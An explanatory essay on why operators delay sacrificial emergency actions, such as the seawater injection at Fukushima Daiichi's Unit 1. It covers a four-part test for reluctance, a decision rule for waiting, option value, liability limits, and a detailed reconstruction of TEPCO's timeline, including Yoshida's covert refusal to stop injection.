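# Reluctance to sacrifice valuable assets in industrial emergencies

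## Emergency actions that destroy what they are used on

In some industrial emergencies, the measure most likely to limit the damage also ruins a valuable piece of equipment. The staff of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station faced that choice in March 2011. An earthquake and a tsunami had knocked out most of the station's power, and over the next few days cooling failed at three reactors. On 12 March, the day after the tsunami, a fire engine was pumping fresh water into one of them, Unit 1, and by midday the supply within reach was running low. The tsunami had left a large pool of seawater in a pit near the reactors, but salt water can end a reactor's working life. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was later accused of holding back the seawater to save the reactor and so making the accident worse. In *The Decision to Inject Seawater*, a statement of December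 2011, TEPCO accepted that seawater can leave a reactor inoperable but disputed the charge, saying that cooling was urgent and that seawater was the only option without fresh water.

Seawater injection is a sacrificial action, meaning an emergency measure that limits harm but destroys or disables something valuable to the person who orders it. Another example is a captain flooding a burning hold, which spoils the cargo. Reluctance here means delay caused by the value of what the action would destroy, when the decision-maker could act, knew that action was needed and had the authority to order it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since it excludes a manager who regrets the loss but gives the order at once, as well as one who would willingly flood the reactor but has no pump. Reluctance is not always a mistake, because a short wait can make sense while a less destructive remedy may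 still work.

Decision-makers weigh the value they believe an asset still has, so someone who thinks a reactor is already badly damaged has less reason to spare it. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Fukushima accident inferred from pressure readings that much of Unit 1's core had probably melted by 02:45 on 12 March, many hours before the fresh water ran out (*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of its interim report, December 2011). The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, had presumed serious core damage shortly after midnight.

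### Cooling a reactor that has shut down

A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down. Shutdown stops the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others, but the fragments left in the fuel are radioactive and give off decay heat. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, this is roughly 7% of the earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day. A reactor that ran at 1,000 megawatts starts with about 70 megawatts of heat to remove. TEPCO estimates in *The Development of and Lessons from the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2013) that five hours after shutdown, the heat from a reactor of about 3,300 megawatts could still boil off a tonne of water in a few minutes.

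If nobody replaces that water, the level in the steel pressure vessel drops until the top of the fuel is exposed. According to TEPCO, the exposed fuel at all three reactors heated up, reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, and melted, damaging the vessel and then the containment, the sealed shell around it. Hydrogen leaked into the reactor buildings and exploded at Units 1 and 3.

Decay heat also raises the pressure in the reactor, which makes it harder to get water in. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's event sequence, reactor pressure fell at first after the shutdown, then rose again once valves had closed off the main steam lines. At 20:07 on 11 March the gauge at Unit 1 read 6.9 megapascals, nearly seventy times atmospheric pressure. The unit's diesel fire pump could reach only 0.69 megapascals, a tenth of that. The fire engines that TEPCO generally used could reach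 0.85, according to the government inquiry, so neither could push water into the reactor at that pressure.

So operators first have to depressurise the vessel by opening relief valves, which let steam out into a large pool of water inside the containment. According to the inquiry, workers at Unit 3 took ten 12-volt batteries from private cars and wired them in series to power a relief valve. Pressure fell from 7.3 megapascals to 0.46 within minutes, and a fire engine was injecting fresh water by 09:25 on 13 March. Releasing steam also lowers the water level over the fuel, so opening the valves before a pump is ready can make the fuel melt sooner.

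As the steam collects in the containment, the pressure rises there too. Venting releases gas through a stack to keep the containment from failing. The gas carries radioactivity, and the amount depends on the route. Gas that has bubbled through the pool leaves over 99% of its iodine in the water, according to the government inquiry, whereas gas taken straight from the upper part of the containment carries far more iodine into the air. Fukushima's staff planned to vent through the pool.

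Recriticality is the restart of the chain reaction in a reactor that has shut down. Control rods normally prevent it by absorbing neutrons, the particles that sustain the reaction. If the rods and fuel have melted out of shape, that protection is less certain, and adding water can help the reaction restart because water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium atoms. Boron also absorbs neutrons, so on the evening of 12 March the station's emergency staff decided to mix boric acid into the seawater for Unit 1.

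Fukushima's reactors boiled water in the vessel and sent the steam directly to the turbines. Feed and bleed is used in pressurised-water reactors, where the water that touches the fuel stays in a closed circuit and heats a second circuit, which makes the steam. If the second circuit fails, operators can pump cold water into the first (the feed) and let hot coolant escape through a valve into the containment (the bleed). This cools the fuel but contaminates the inside of the building with radioactive water. A crew may have to order it while the reactor is still undamaged and colleagues are trying to repair the second circuit, so there is a great deal left to save, probably much more than there was at Unit 1 by the time anyone prepared to pump seawater.

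### Equipment, income and the public

Operators may be unwilling to lose equipment, income or both. Injecting seawater into a reactor ruins it, so the owner loses the equipment and the income from selling its electricity. A refinery that stops for a week over a suspected leak loses the week's sales but no machinery. Feed and bleed falls between these two cases, because the plant may run again after a long and expensive clean-up.

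Venting does little harm to the plant, but it puts people downwind at some risk and can damage their trust in whoever runs the station. An operator who hesitates to vent may be thinking of them and not of the company. At Unit 1, the government inquiry reports, TEPCO and the prefectural government agreed to postpone venting until residents of a nearby town had left. They delayed deliberately because they were concerned about the effects of venting, but this differs from delaying to save a reactor. An owner who waits in order to save equipment or income leaves the neighbours exposed for the owner's benefit. Concern about public trust is harder to classify, because a utility that loses that trust may also lose its licence to operate, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which loss the utility is worried about.

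### Four questions to ask of a delay

To call a delay reluctance, one has to answer yes to each of four questions, which together make up the four-part test:

1. Was the action possible, with the people, tools and access available at the time?
2. Did the person who had to decide know that it was needed?
3. Did that person have the authority to order it?
4. Did the value of the asset cause the delay?

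In the second question, "knowing" means that the information available to the decision-maker indicated the action clearly enough, since nobody has certainty in an emergency. The fourth question is about cause, and in practice it is whether the order would have come sooner if the asset had been worthless. Delay can count as reluctance only from the time when the first three conditions all held, however bad the earlier hours look in a timeline.

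Yoshida ordered preparations for venting Unit 1 at 00:06 on 12 March, nearly eight and a half hours after the unit lost power at about 15:37 the previous day. The government inquiry attributed the delay to a misunderstanding of the plant's condition and found no evidence of the hesitation that critics had seen in it. For most of the evening, Yoshida believed that the isolation condenser, a cooling system that works without pumps, was still running. He and his staff went on trusting it even though the control-room crew had concluded by 18:25 that it was not working properly. At about 23:50 he learned that containment pressure was 0.600 megapascals, above the permitted maximum of 0.528, and he gave the order 16 minutes later. Reluctance could therefore explain at most those 16 minutes of the delay before the order. The inquiry's report was an interim one, and the committee had not yet questioned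 the prime minister, among others, but the timeline strongly supports its conclusion on this point.

Misunderstanding of that kind is one of four recurring rival explanations. Another is ignorance of the plant's state, which means a case fails the second question. A third is physical obstacles, which mean it fails the first, and Fukushima had many of them. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a review by an American expert committee, lists flooded equipment, impassable roads, failed instruments and crews reading procedures by flashlight. The procedures did not cover a complete loss of power. At Unit 1, the crew who went to open a water-injection valve by hand found the wheel stiff and had brought the wrong key for the door.

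Unclear authority is less visible and can delay action just as long. At 17:12 on 11 March, Yoshida told his staff to look into injecting water with fire engines. He had the authority to give that order, but the emergency centre's twelve teams had duties drawn up for foreseen accidents, and none of those duties covered this task. According to the government inquiry, no team took the job seriously as its own until about 02:00. No TEPCO employee on site could operate a fire engine, so the work then fell to contractors, whose agreement with TEPCO did not include it.

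The remaining rival explanation is that the decision-maker holds back because the action itself might create a new danger. Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked about recriticality before he approved the use of seawater. His question was about safety, even though any delay it caused would also have kept salt out of the reactor for longer. The wait for residents to leave before venting was also about safety. Such delays may be unwise, but they fail the fourth question because the motive is safety.

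A delay alone is not enough to tell why someone waited. In an invented case, a batch of resin starts to overheat in a chemical plant at 01:00. Flooding the vessel with a quenching agent would stop the reaction, but it would also solidify the resin and ruin the vessel. The shift supervisor orders the flood at 03:00, and the log records only those two times. She may have waited because she hoped to save the vessel, which would be reluctance. But the quench valve may have jammed, and a fitter may have needed until 03:00 to free it. A stuck thermometer may have shown a normal temperature until a few minutes before she acted. She may have believed that only the plant manager could give the order, and he was not answering his phone. Or she may have feared that the quench would foam over and send toxic vapour towards the houses next door.

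To choose between these, an investigator needs the fitter's job sheet, the temperature trace, the phone records, and above all a record of what the supervisor told her colleagues at the time. Even then, the answer may be mixed. She may have waited for the manager partly because she did not want to be the one who wrote off the vessel. In that case, the useful question is whether she would have waited as long if the vessel had already been due for scrap.

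### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence answers all four questions well.

- Decision theory can show how long a careful operator should wait, given the odds and the costs, but not that any real operator waited for that reason.
- Official inquiries can establish from logs and interviews who knew what and when, but they see motive only indirectly, and the National Research Council cautions that hindsight makes decisions easy to second-guess and that gaps remain in the record.
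- Simulator studies can time trained crews in an emergency whose true state the researchers know, but no crew in a simulator stands to lose a real plant.
- Laboratory experiments can change the value of what is at stake and hold everything else constant, which is the most direct way to isolate its effect, but the stakes are usually small and the participants have rarely run anything dangerous.
- Rules against hesitation show that the people who wrote them thought it likely enough to guard against, but not how often it happens.
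- Public statements by AI developers about the incidents of 2026, in which they had to decide whether to stop valuable systems, give dates and stated reasons, but the companies choose what to disclose and have an interest in looking prompt.

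## When waiting is reasonable and when it is not

An operator who could take a sacrificial action often has a cheaper remedy in progress, such as a crew repairing a pump. If the repair works in time, it saves both the plant and the neighbours. If it takes too long, the disaster happens and probably destroys the plant as well. A short calculation can show how much danger is worth accepting to give the crew more time.

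### A rule for a single wait

Suppose the operator can either act now or wait once, for a fixed period, and then act if the repair has failed. Four quantities matter:

- C is the value of the asset that the action would destroy.
- L is the further loss in a disaster, on top of the asset itself.
- q is the chance that the cheaper remedy works during the wait, if no disaster comes first.
- h is the chance that waiting brings the disaster.

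Acting now costs C for certain. Waiting can end in three ways. With probability h the disaster comes and costs L + C, because it takes the asset too. With probability (1 − h)q the repair works and nobody loses anything. Otherwise neither happens, and the operator sacrifices the asset after all, at a cost of C. The average cost of waiting is therefore:

h(L + C) + (1 − h)(1 − q)C

Multiplied out, this equals C + hL − (1 − h)qC. Waiting is better than acting when the total is less than C, which means that hL must be smaller than (1 − h)qC. Rearranged, the condition is:

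h/(1 − h) < qC/L

The left side is the odds of disaster, which nearly equal h when the risk is small. The asset's value matters only on the right side, as something the repair might save. Its loss in a disaster does not affect the comparison, because acting would also destroy it.

In an invented example, a plant is worth $2 billion, the possible further loss is $100 billion, and a repair has an even chance of working. Here qC/L is 0.01, so waiting makes sense only if h, the risk of the further loss while waiting, is below about 1%. At a risk of 0.5%, waiting costs $1.5 billion on average, compared with $2 billion for acting at once. At 3%, waiting costs about $4 billion.

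The limit depends heavily on the inputs. An owner who would pay only 10 billion of the 100 billion and ignores the rest would accept a risk of about 9%. If there is already a 90% chance that the plant is beyond saving, acting sacrifices only a tenth of its value on average, so 0.1C replaces C and the limit falls to about 0.1%.

| Situation (q = 0.5) | Asset value counted, billions | Further loss counted, billions | Highest acceptable h |
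|---|---|---|---|
| Plant intact, everyone's losses counted | 2 | 100 | about 1% |
| Plant intact, only the owner's losses counted | 2 | 10 | about 9% |
| Plant 90% likely to be ruined, everyone's losses counted | 0.2 | 100 | about 0.1% |
| Plant 90% likely to be ruined, only the owner's losses counted | 0.2 | 10 | about 1% |

Errors in these inputs multiply together. Suppose the plant is probably ruined, but its owner still values it at the full 2 billion and counts only its own share of the damage. The owner would then accept a 9% risk, about ninety times the correct limit of 0.1%.

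Waiting is reasonable if it passes the test with honest inputs, even if it ends badly. A wait that fails the test can come from three errors: ignoring external loss (the damage that falls on people other than the owner), overestimating what the asset is still worth, or underestimating how fast the situation is getting worse. The fourth question of the four-part test, whether the order would have come sooner if the asset had been worthless, amounts to setting C to zero, which also reduces the limit to zero and leaves no reason to wait.

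### Option value

The theory behind the rule comes largely from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness area that nobody can restore once a developer builds on it. If people may later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now has an extra value. A planner who decides as if no new information will arrive misses that value. This holds even if the planner is not risk-averse.

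In the same year, Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) studied a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible choices too often. In an invented example, a road through a forest would save 10 million euros compared with a longer route. The forest is equally likely to prove worth nothing or 18 million, so its average value is 9 million. A planner who uses the average builds at once and expects to gain 1 million. A planner who waits to learn the forest's value builds only if it is worthless, and so expects to gain half of 10 million, or 5 million. Waiting is therefore better if the delay costs less than 4 million.

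That difference of 4 million is option value, the gain from postponing an irreversible act. Environmental economists usually call it quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn are all present. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) likewise concluded that companies should commit to an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

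The waiting rule has the same form. The option value is (1 − h)qC, the average amount the repair would save, and the cost of delay is hL. In the worked example, at a risk of 0.5%, the option value is about $1 billion and the cost of delay is $0.5 billion, so waiting is better by about $0.5 billion.

Economists disagree about how widely this effect applies. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggests that it holds more often than most of the literature had recognised, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. For emergencies, a more important limit is the kind of learning involved. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption may not hold in an emergency. If the gauges are dead and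 nobody has started the repair, the crew learns almost nothing by waiting an hour, and q is close to zero. Sometimes the crew can learn only by acting, as when it has to start pumping water into a vessel to find out whether it leaks.

### When waiting is irreversible too

In the forest example, waiting a year delays the decision but leaves both the trees and the choice intact. In the waiting rule, h is therefore zero, so any chance of a cheaper remedy justifies waiting. This is the usual argument for patience, and it depends on waiting being harmless.

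Emergencies do not meet that condition. Flooding a reactor with seawater may be irreversible, but so is a melted core, a poisoned river or a death. Waiting keeps open the option of saving the plant but puts at risk the option of avoiding the disaster. Acting early therefore has option value too. The OECD notes that ordinary policy can also involve irreversible losses on both sides, since benefits can disappear for good, and so can money spent on specialised equipment that has no other use, such as a fishing fleet.

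When either choice could lead to an irreversible loss, a general preference for keeping options open doesn't help the operator decide. The operator has to compare the size and likelihood of the two losses. In the example, the possible disaster would cost fifty times as much as the plant, so even a small chance of it outweighs a good chance of saving the plant. But the same comparison can favour waiting. If the further loss were only 4 billion dollars, the limit on h would be about 20%, and an operator who destroyed a 2-billion-dollar plant at the first sign of trouble would usually be making a mistake.

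### Losses that fall on other people

External loss can cause delay when the risk is between the 1% limit and the 9% limit. At a risk of 3%, waiting costs the owner in the example about 1.3 billion dollars on average, while acting would cost 2 billion. An owner who understood the danger perfectly could therefore still prefer to wait, for sound financial reasons. Waiting also costs the neighbours 2.7 billion on average.

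*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why courts often can't close this gap by making the owner pay for all the damage. A company cannot pay more than it has, so it treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility with assets of 100 million dollars that decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions.

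In Shavell's model, an owner chooses a level of care, x, which takes effort or money and lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The best level for everyone minimises x + p(x)ℓ, where ℓ is the full harm. An owner whose assets, y, are less than ℓ can lose only y. If that owner is indifferent to risk, it minimises x + p(x)y and so takes less care. Shavell showed that under strict liability, where whoever causes the harm pays for it however careful they were, owners with few enough assets take no care. Above that level of assets, care rises with wealth.

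His model concerns precautions in general, which include expensive ones such as sacrificial actions. A company that owns a reactor and nothing else would lose the reactor whether it used seawater or suffered the disaster. For this owner, L is zero and h has no upper limit, so it will prefer to wait as long as the repair has any chance of working.

Shavell found that a negligence rule does better than strict liability, because an owner who takes proper care then pays nothing if an accident happens anyway. This gives even a fairly poor owner a strong reason to be careful. The advantage may be small in an emergency, though, because it exists only when some risk remains after the sacrificial action. If the action removes the danger completely, an owner who acts in time owes nothing under either rule.

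Limited assets may not reduce care in practice. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, showed that when owners dislike risk, some who could not pay for the harm in full spend more on care than some who could. Managers also risk losing their jobs and sometimes their liberty, besides the company's money. Shavell's possible remedies include criminal penalties, direct safety regulation and making a parent company liable for its subsidiary.

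He also examines compulsory liability insurance, which works well if insurers can see how careful the owner is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, he finds, a fully insured owner takes no care. An emergency that lasts a few hours is probably close to this second case, since no insurer can adjust a premium while the pressure is rising. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) adds that requiring minimum assets can improve decisions but may also keep out companies whose activities would have been worthwhile. Insurance on the plant itself should have the opposite effect to liability cover, because it reduces C for the owner. The maritime custom of general average does much the same by sharing the cost of a sacrifice among everyone whose property it saves.

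### Wrong about the asset, or wrong about the danger

An operator who counts every neighbour's loss can still wait too long by thinking the asset is in better shape than it is. Because C and q appear in the rule only as a product, overestimating the chance of repair by a factor of two doubles the acceptable risk, just as overestimating the plant's value by the same factor does.

An out-of-date belief can easily lead to this error. In *How to design a safety organization* (2012), David Woods, who studies how people manage complex and risky systems, draws on earlier studies to describe how people in a changing situation can get stuck in one interpretation and miss or explain away the information that should make them revise it. Early warning signs are always uncertain, so an innocent explanation is usually available. Fukushima's emergency staff made much the same mistake with the isolation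 condenser. Woods contrasts skilled weather forecasters, who start a shift by looking for the unsettled part of the picture and follow up small discrepancies, with less skilled ones, who mostly react to whatever demands their attention. An operator who worked like the skilled forecasters would keep asking whether the plant was still worth saving.

An operator who underestimates how fast an emergency is developing will also underestimate h. Suppose the operator in the example puts the risk at 0.5% when it is really 5%. The operator believes that waiting costs 1.5 billion dollars on average, half a billion less than acting. Waiting actually costs about 6 billion on average, three times as much as acting.

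People probably make this mistake most often when conditions have been stable for a while. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, uses "brittleness" to mean a rapid collapse in performance once events push a system past the range it can handle. In a brittle plant, h can stay low for hours and then jump. If the water level is about to reach the top of the fuel, two quiet hours are weak evidence that the third will be quiet too.

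Not all three errors count as reluctance. An owner who understands the danger but ignores the neighbours is reluctant in the full sense, provided the action was possible and within the owner's authority. An owner who overrates a damaged plant is also reluctant, because the delay comes from the value the owner sees in it, even though that value is mostly imaginary. An operator who misjudges the speed may not know that action is needed, and in that case the delay fails the second question of the test. An outsider may not be able to tell whether a company that waits at a true risk of 5% is disregarding its neighbours or sincerely believes that the risk is 0.5%.

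### Ten more minutes

The model's largest gap is that it includes only one wait. Real operators can usually decide again every few minutes, and a series of waits that each look reasonable can add up to an unreasonable delay.

At the plant with a 1% limit, a crew leader might report an even chance of finishing the repair within ten minutes. The risk of disaster in those ten minutes is 0.8%, so the manager waits. Ten minutes later the crew leader makes the same report, and the manager waits again. If this continues for two hours, the manager will have waited twelve times, and the combined risk will be about 9%. If the manager had known at the start that the repair had an even chance of being finished within two hours, it would have been right to act at once.

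The mistake here is overestimating q. A crew that has missed several deadlines is less likely to meet the next one, so the manager should lower the estimate each time. Once q drops below about 40%, a ten-minute wait at a risk of 0.8% no longer passes the test. A related mistake is to compare the chance of success over the whole repair with the risk over only the next few minutes. If a repair has a 50% chance of succeeding within two hours, spread evenly over that time, its chance in any ten minutes is under 6%, and the acceptable risk for those ten minutes is about 0.11%.

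Persisting can still be right. If the repair is a fixed two-hour job and the crew really is ten minutes from the end, nearly all the danger has passed, and the remaining 0.8% risk is worth accepting even though starting the repair was a mistake. "We're nearly there" is a good argument when it's true, but a crew can say it in good faith twelve times in a row. A manager can guard against this by limiting the total wait at the start, before the crew has done work it will be reluctant to abandon.

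The model simplifies other things too:

- The action works immediately. In practice hoses need laying and valves need opening, so the risk during preparation belongs in the calculation. A crew can often prepare while the repair continues, which shortens the later delay without giving up the asset.
- The action works perfectly and is safe. A sacrifice that might fail, or might cause a new accident, is worth less than the rule implies.
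- The loss stays the same size. If each hour of delay also makes the eventual disaster worse, waiting is less attractive.
- The remedy and the disaster are independent. Often they are not, because the damage that raises h, such as a fire spreading through a cable room, also makes the repair harder.
- The operator can estimate the probabilities and cares only about averages. Acting is a certain loss while waiting is a gamble, and experiments suggest that many people find the gamble more attractive than the averages justify.

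### Sacrifice judgements

Much of the delay in an emergency may stem from how an organisation treats safety on ordinary days. James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, wrote in 1997 about the need to balance production against protection. Woods and Cook (1999), in *Characteristics of Patient Safety*, argue that all real work involves trading risk against other goals, such as production, and that people judge the risk with only partial accuracy.

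Woods distinguishes acute goals, such as this week's output, from chronic goals, such as safety, which an organisation has to maintain all the time. When pressure to meet acute goals rises, people who are working hard to cope cut back on the chronic ones. Safety margins shrink, and nobody sees by how much because information is scattered between departments. Woods used this pattern to explain the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and observed that spending on safety matters most when an organisation feels least able to afford it.

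In resilience engineering, the school of safety research that Woods helped to found, a sacrifice judgement is a decision to give up some production or efficiency for a time in order to reduce risk. The term is broader than "sacrificial action" because it includes postponing a launch or slowing a production line, where C is only lost time. Some writers use similar terms in the opposite sense. *Success and sacrificing decisions in the field*, from the International Association of Wildland Fire, uses "sacrificing decision" for a road crew's choice to give up safety to keep to the schedule. When their traffic control was more than two hours late, the crew asked their boss whether they could run across the road to remove some tape, and he agreed.

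Woods's remedy is a safety group inside the organisation with its own funding and leaders who answer to someone outside the normal chain of command. The group needs enough independence to challenge senior managers and enough involvement in daily work to know what is going on. He admits that these demands conflict. A group that keeps raising doubts discourages production, and if it offers no practical help, managers tend to sideline it.

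Hindsight makes such judgements harder still. In the worked example at a risk of 2%, acting at once is clearly right, because waiting costs 3 billion dollars on average. Yet in 49% of such cases the repair would have worked and no disaster would have come, and an organisation that judges its managers only by results would blame them for destroying a plant that could have survived.

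## Seawater injection at Fukushima Daiichi

Critics accused TEPCO's managers of trying for too long to save a reactor. Eight days after the earthquake, Shirouzu, Dvorak and colleagues reported in *Bid to 'Protect Assets' Slowed Reactor Fight* (Wall Street Journal, 19 March 2011) that TEPCO had considered using seawater on one reactor by the morning of 12 March but did not do so until that evening, after an explosion and an order from the prime minister. People involved in the effort told the newspaper that TEPCO had held back because it worried about its long-term investment in the plant.

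The only person the reporters named as saying this was Akira Omoto, a former TEPCO executive who sat on the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, an official advisory body. He said TEPCO "hesitated because it tried to protect its assets", but that both the company and the government had good reason to avoid seawater early on, because it would have made the vessel unusable and the fuel was still under water and undamaged. In terms of the waiting rule, Omoto was saying that the asset was still worth a lot and the danger was not yet high. A TEPCO spokesman told the newspaper that the company had been trying to judge the right moment, with the safety of the whole plant in mind.

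In December 2011, TEPCO gave a fuller answer, listing what its staff had done at Unit 1 and when. The Japanese original, *福島第一原子力発電所１号機の海水注入の判断*, is more guarded than the English translation. In the original, TEPCO undertakes only to set out the facts it has confirmed so far about whether it hesitated. The translation presents the same facts as TEPCO's steps in deciding to use seawater despite the risk to the reactor. Both versions cover only Unit 1, although the best evidence of concern for the equipment comes from Units 2 and 3.

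The table gives approximate times from the government inquiry, except for the start of seawater injection at Unit 2, which comes from Shirouzu and colleagues.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 3 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida orders seawater preparations | 12 March, 12:00 | 13 March, soon after 03:55 | 13 March, just after 12:00 |
| Seawater hoses first ready | 12 March, 19:04 | 13 March, 07:00 | 13 March, late afternoon |
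| Fire engines pump fresh water | 12 March, 04:00 to 14:53, with breaks | 13 March, 09:25 to 12:20 | Never |
| Seawater injection starts | 12 March, 19:04 | 13 March, 13:12 | 14 March, evening |

### What salt water does to a reactor

Seawater at first removes heat about as well as fresh water, but it leaves almost all its salt behind when it boils. A tonne of seawater holds about 35 kilograms of salt, so a reactor that boils off 10 tonnes an hour would collect about 8 tonnes of salt in a day. Salt can form a crust on the fuel and narrow the channels between the rods, so seawater becomes a worse coolant the longer a crew relies on it. This is a good reason to go back to fresh water as soon as there is enough, but not to leave the fuel dry in the meantime.

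The chloride in the salt also attacks stainless steel, especially when the metal is hot and under stress. This corrosion is the main reason a reactor may never run again after seawater injection. It is usually too slow to matter in the first hours of an emergency, so someone who objects to seawater then because of corrosion is probably thinking about the reactor's future.

Recriticality is a different kind of objection because it also applies to fresh water. Seawater may be slightly safer, since chlorine absorbs some neutrons. The prime minister asked about recriticality on the evening of 12 March, but fresh water had been going into Unit 1 since before dawn that day. If the risk had been serious, the remedy was to add boron, but the station added it only after seawater had been flowing for more than an hour and a half.

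### Unit 1: from fresh water to seawater

At 17:12 on 11 March, Yoshida told his staff to look into using fire engines, but nobody took on the job for about nine hours. Between 02:00 and 03:00, contractors drove a fire engine to Unit 1's turbine building to find the hose port. They searched by the engine's lights among cars piled up by the tsunami, and came back without finding it. On a second trip they took a man who had helped to install the building's fire equipment, and found the port behind a bent shutter frame.

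At about 04:00, workers emptied the fire engine's own tank, 1,300 litres, into the line to the reactor. The inquiry counts this as the start of freshwater injection. TEPCO puts the start at 05:46, by which time a crew had connected the engine to a cistern by hose and could pump without driving back and forth. Between those times, the contractors withdrew because of the radiation and returned only when TEPCO agreed to send its own firefighters with them.

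The flow was still poor. The cistern had room for only one hose, so the crew had to stop pumping and pull the hose out whenever another engine brought more water. They pumped about 80 tonnes in roughly nine hours, or about 9 tonnes an hour. TEPCO's procedures for Unit 3 called for 25 tonnes an hour even when the reactor had been shut down for more than 20 hours. Unit 1 had a little under 60% of Unit 3's power, so its equivalent rate would be about 15 tonnes an hour.

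This shortfall supports the critics' case. According to Shirouzu and colleagues, a TEPCO spokesman mentioned seawater as an option at a 06:00 press briefing on 12 March. The reactor could have used more water that morning than the cisterns were providing, but no seawater went in for another 13 hours.

Physical obstacles explain much of that time. The station is beside the Pacific, but no pump can raise water by suction more than about ten metres, and the ground where the fire engines could park was at least that far above the sea. The crew rejected the nearest quay as too low and too distant. Eventually they found the pit in front of Unit 3 that the tsunami had filled, and they lined up three fire engines to pump water from there to Unit 1. By late morning the station had five engines, but four were pumping or carrying fresh water and the fifth was near Units 5 and 6. To build the same line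 earlier, Yoshida would have had to take engines away from the only working water supply.

At about noon he ordered his staff to plan a seawater line for when the fresh water ran out. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, approved the decision. Shimizu had been travelling when the earthquake struck and had reached headquarters only at about 09:00. The inquiry found that nobody at headquarters or at the government's local emergency centre opposed the use of seawater. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, and the senior TEPCO representative at the prime minister's office also assumed that seawater would be used once the fresh water ran out.

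The cistern ran dry at 14:53, and a minute later Yoshida ordered the seawater injection. The crew then laid out the engines and hoses and had almost finished by 15:30, 36 minutes after the order. They hadn't done this between noon and 14:53 partly because they were still looking for a source of seawater and needed the engines for fresh water. A wish to save the reactor would be a poor explanation for the delay, because an owner who hoped to avoid seawater could still have prepared the line without harming the reactor and left the pump off.

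At 15:36 the reactor building exploded. The blast injured five workers and broke the windows of the three fire engines, and debris cut the hoses, but the pumps still worked. Yoshida could not send anyone back until about 17:20, after his staff had accounted for the workers and checked the area. As it grew dark, a crew moved radioactive wreckage, collected new hoses from hydrants and laid them over several hundred metres. Seawater began to flow at 19:04.

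Unit 1 had received no water for 4 hours and 11 minutes, and the explosion caused about three and a half hours of that gap. If the hoses had been ready when the cistern ran dry, the reactor would have received about 43 minutes of seawater before the blast cut them. The delay before noon largely fails the first question of the four-part test, because nobody had found seawater that the fire engines could reach. Between noon and 19:04, Yoshida knew what was needed and had the authority to order it, but there is no sign that the reactor's value held him back. He had presumed since midnight that the core was badly damaged, so he had little reason to try to save it.

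### The order to stop

Yoshida then had to decide whether to obey an order to stop pumping seawater. At about 17:55, Banri Kaieda, the minister of economy, trade and industry, had already given TEPCO a spoken order under the law on nuclear reactors to fill Unit 1 with seawater. That order came almost six hours after Yoshida's own decision to use seawater, so it cannot have overcome any reluctance at the station.

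Kaieda, Prime Minister Kan and several advisers were meanwhile discussing the matter on the fifth floor of the prime minister's office. Kan asked what seawater might do to the reactor and whether it might cause recriticality. Madarame replied that there was little need to worry about that. He and Ichiro Takekuro, TEPCO's representative, both said that injecting water had to come first, even if it was seawater. Kan was not fully convinced. According to *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the inquiry's final report of July 2012, ministers had come to distrust officials who stayed silent in this discussion or gave answers that were hard to follow.

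Takekuro knew the explosion had damaged the hoses and said the crew might need another hour or two, so the group took a break until about 19:30. An official divided Kan's questions among the organisations present. Takekuro had to find out whether the station had pumps for seawater, whether the pipes were intact, and whether operators could control the reactor afterwards. He rang Yoshida, who told him the seawater was already flowing. Takekuro asked him to stop the injection because the discussion was still going on.

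TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* puts this contact at about 19:25. Staff at headquarters assumed that Kan, as head of the government's nuclear emergency headquarters, was still taking advice on whether seawater was necessary, and felt they could not continue without his approval. Takekuro expected to settle the matter quickly and thought the pause would be short. Sakae Muto, a TEPCO vice president at the local emergency centre, agreed with headquarters that the injection had to stop.

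Yoshida disagreed. If he stopped the injection, nobody could tell him when he could restart it, and the reactor would get steadily worse. He called over the man in charge of the injection and told him, too quietly for the videoconference microphone to pick up, to ignore the order he was about to give. Then he ordered the injection stopped, loudly enough for the whole room to hear. The pumps kept running, and only a handful of people knew.

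Kan approved seawater injection soon after the meeting resumed. At about 20:20 Yoshida announced that injection would restart, and TEPCO described the earlier pumping as a test. The company maintained this account for more than two months. *TEPCO continued seawater injection at reactor without interruption* (2011), a Kyodo News report published by the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, gives the version TEPCO withdrew on 26 May, in which injection stopped after 21 minutes and resumed 55 minutes later. Muto called Yoshida's decision to keep injecting technically reasonable, but said the company was considering punishing him for not reporting it promptly.

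The deception probably made the original charge look stronger. Shirouzu and colleagues wrote that seawater injection began at 20:20, the time given in the false official account. It actually began 76 minutes earlier, before Kan's approval rather than after it.

The order to stop was given because Kan had not yet approved the injection. None of the questions Takekuro had to answer were about the reactor's value or future use. Headquarters would have had the same difficulty if Unit 1 had been due for demolition, so this episode fails the fourth question of the test.

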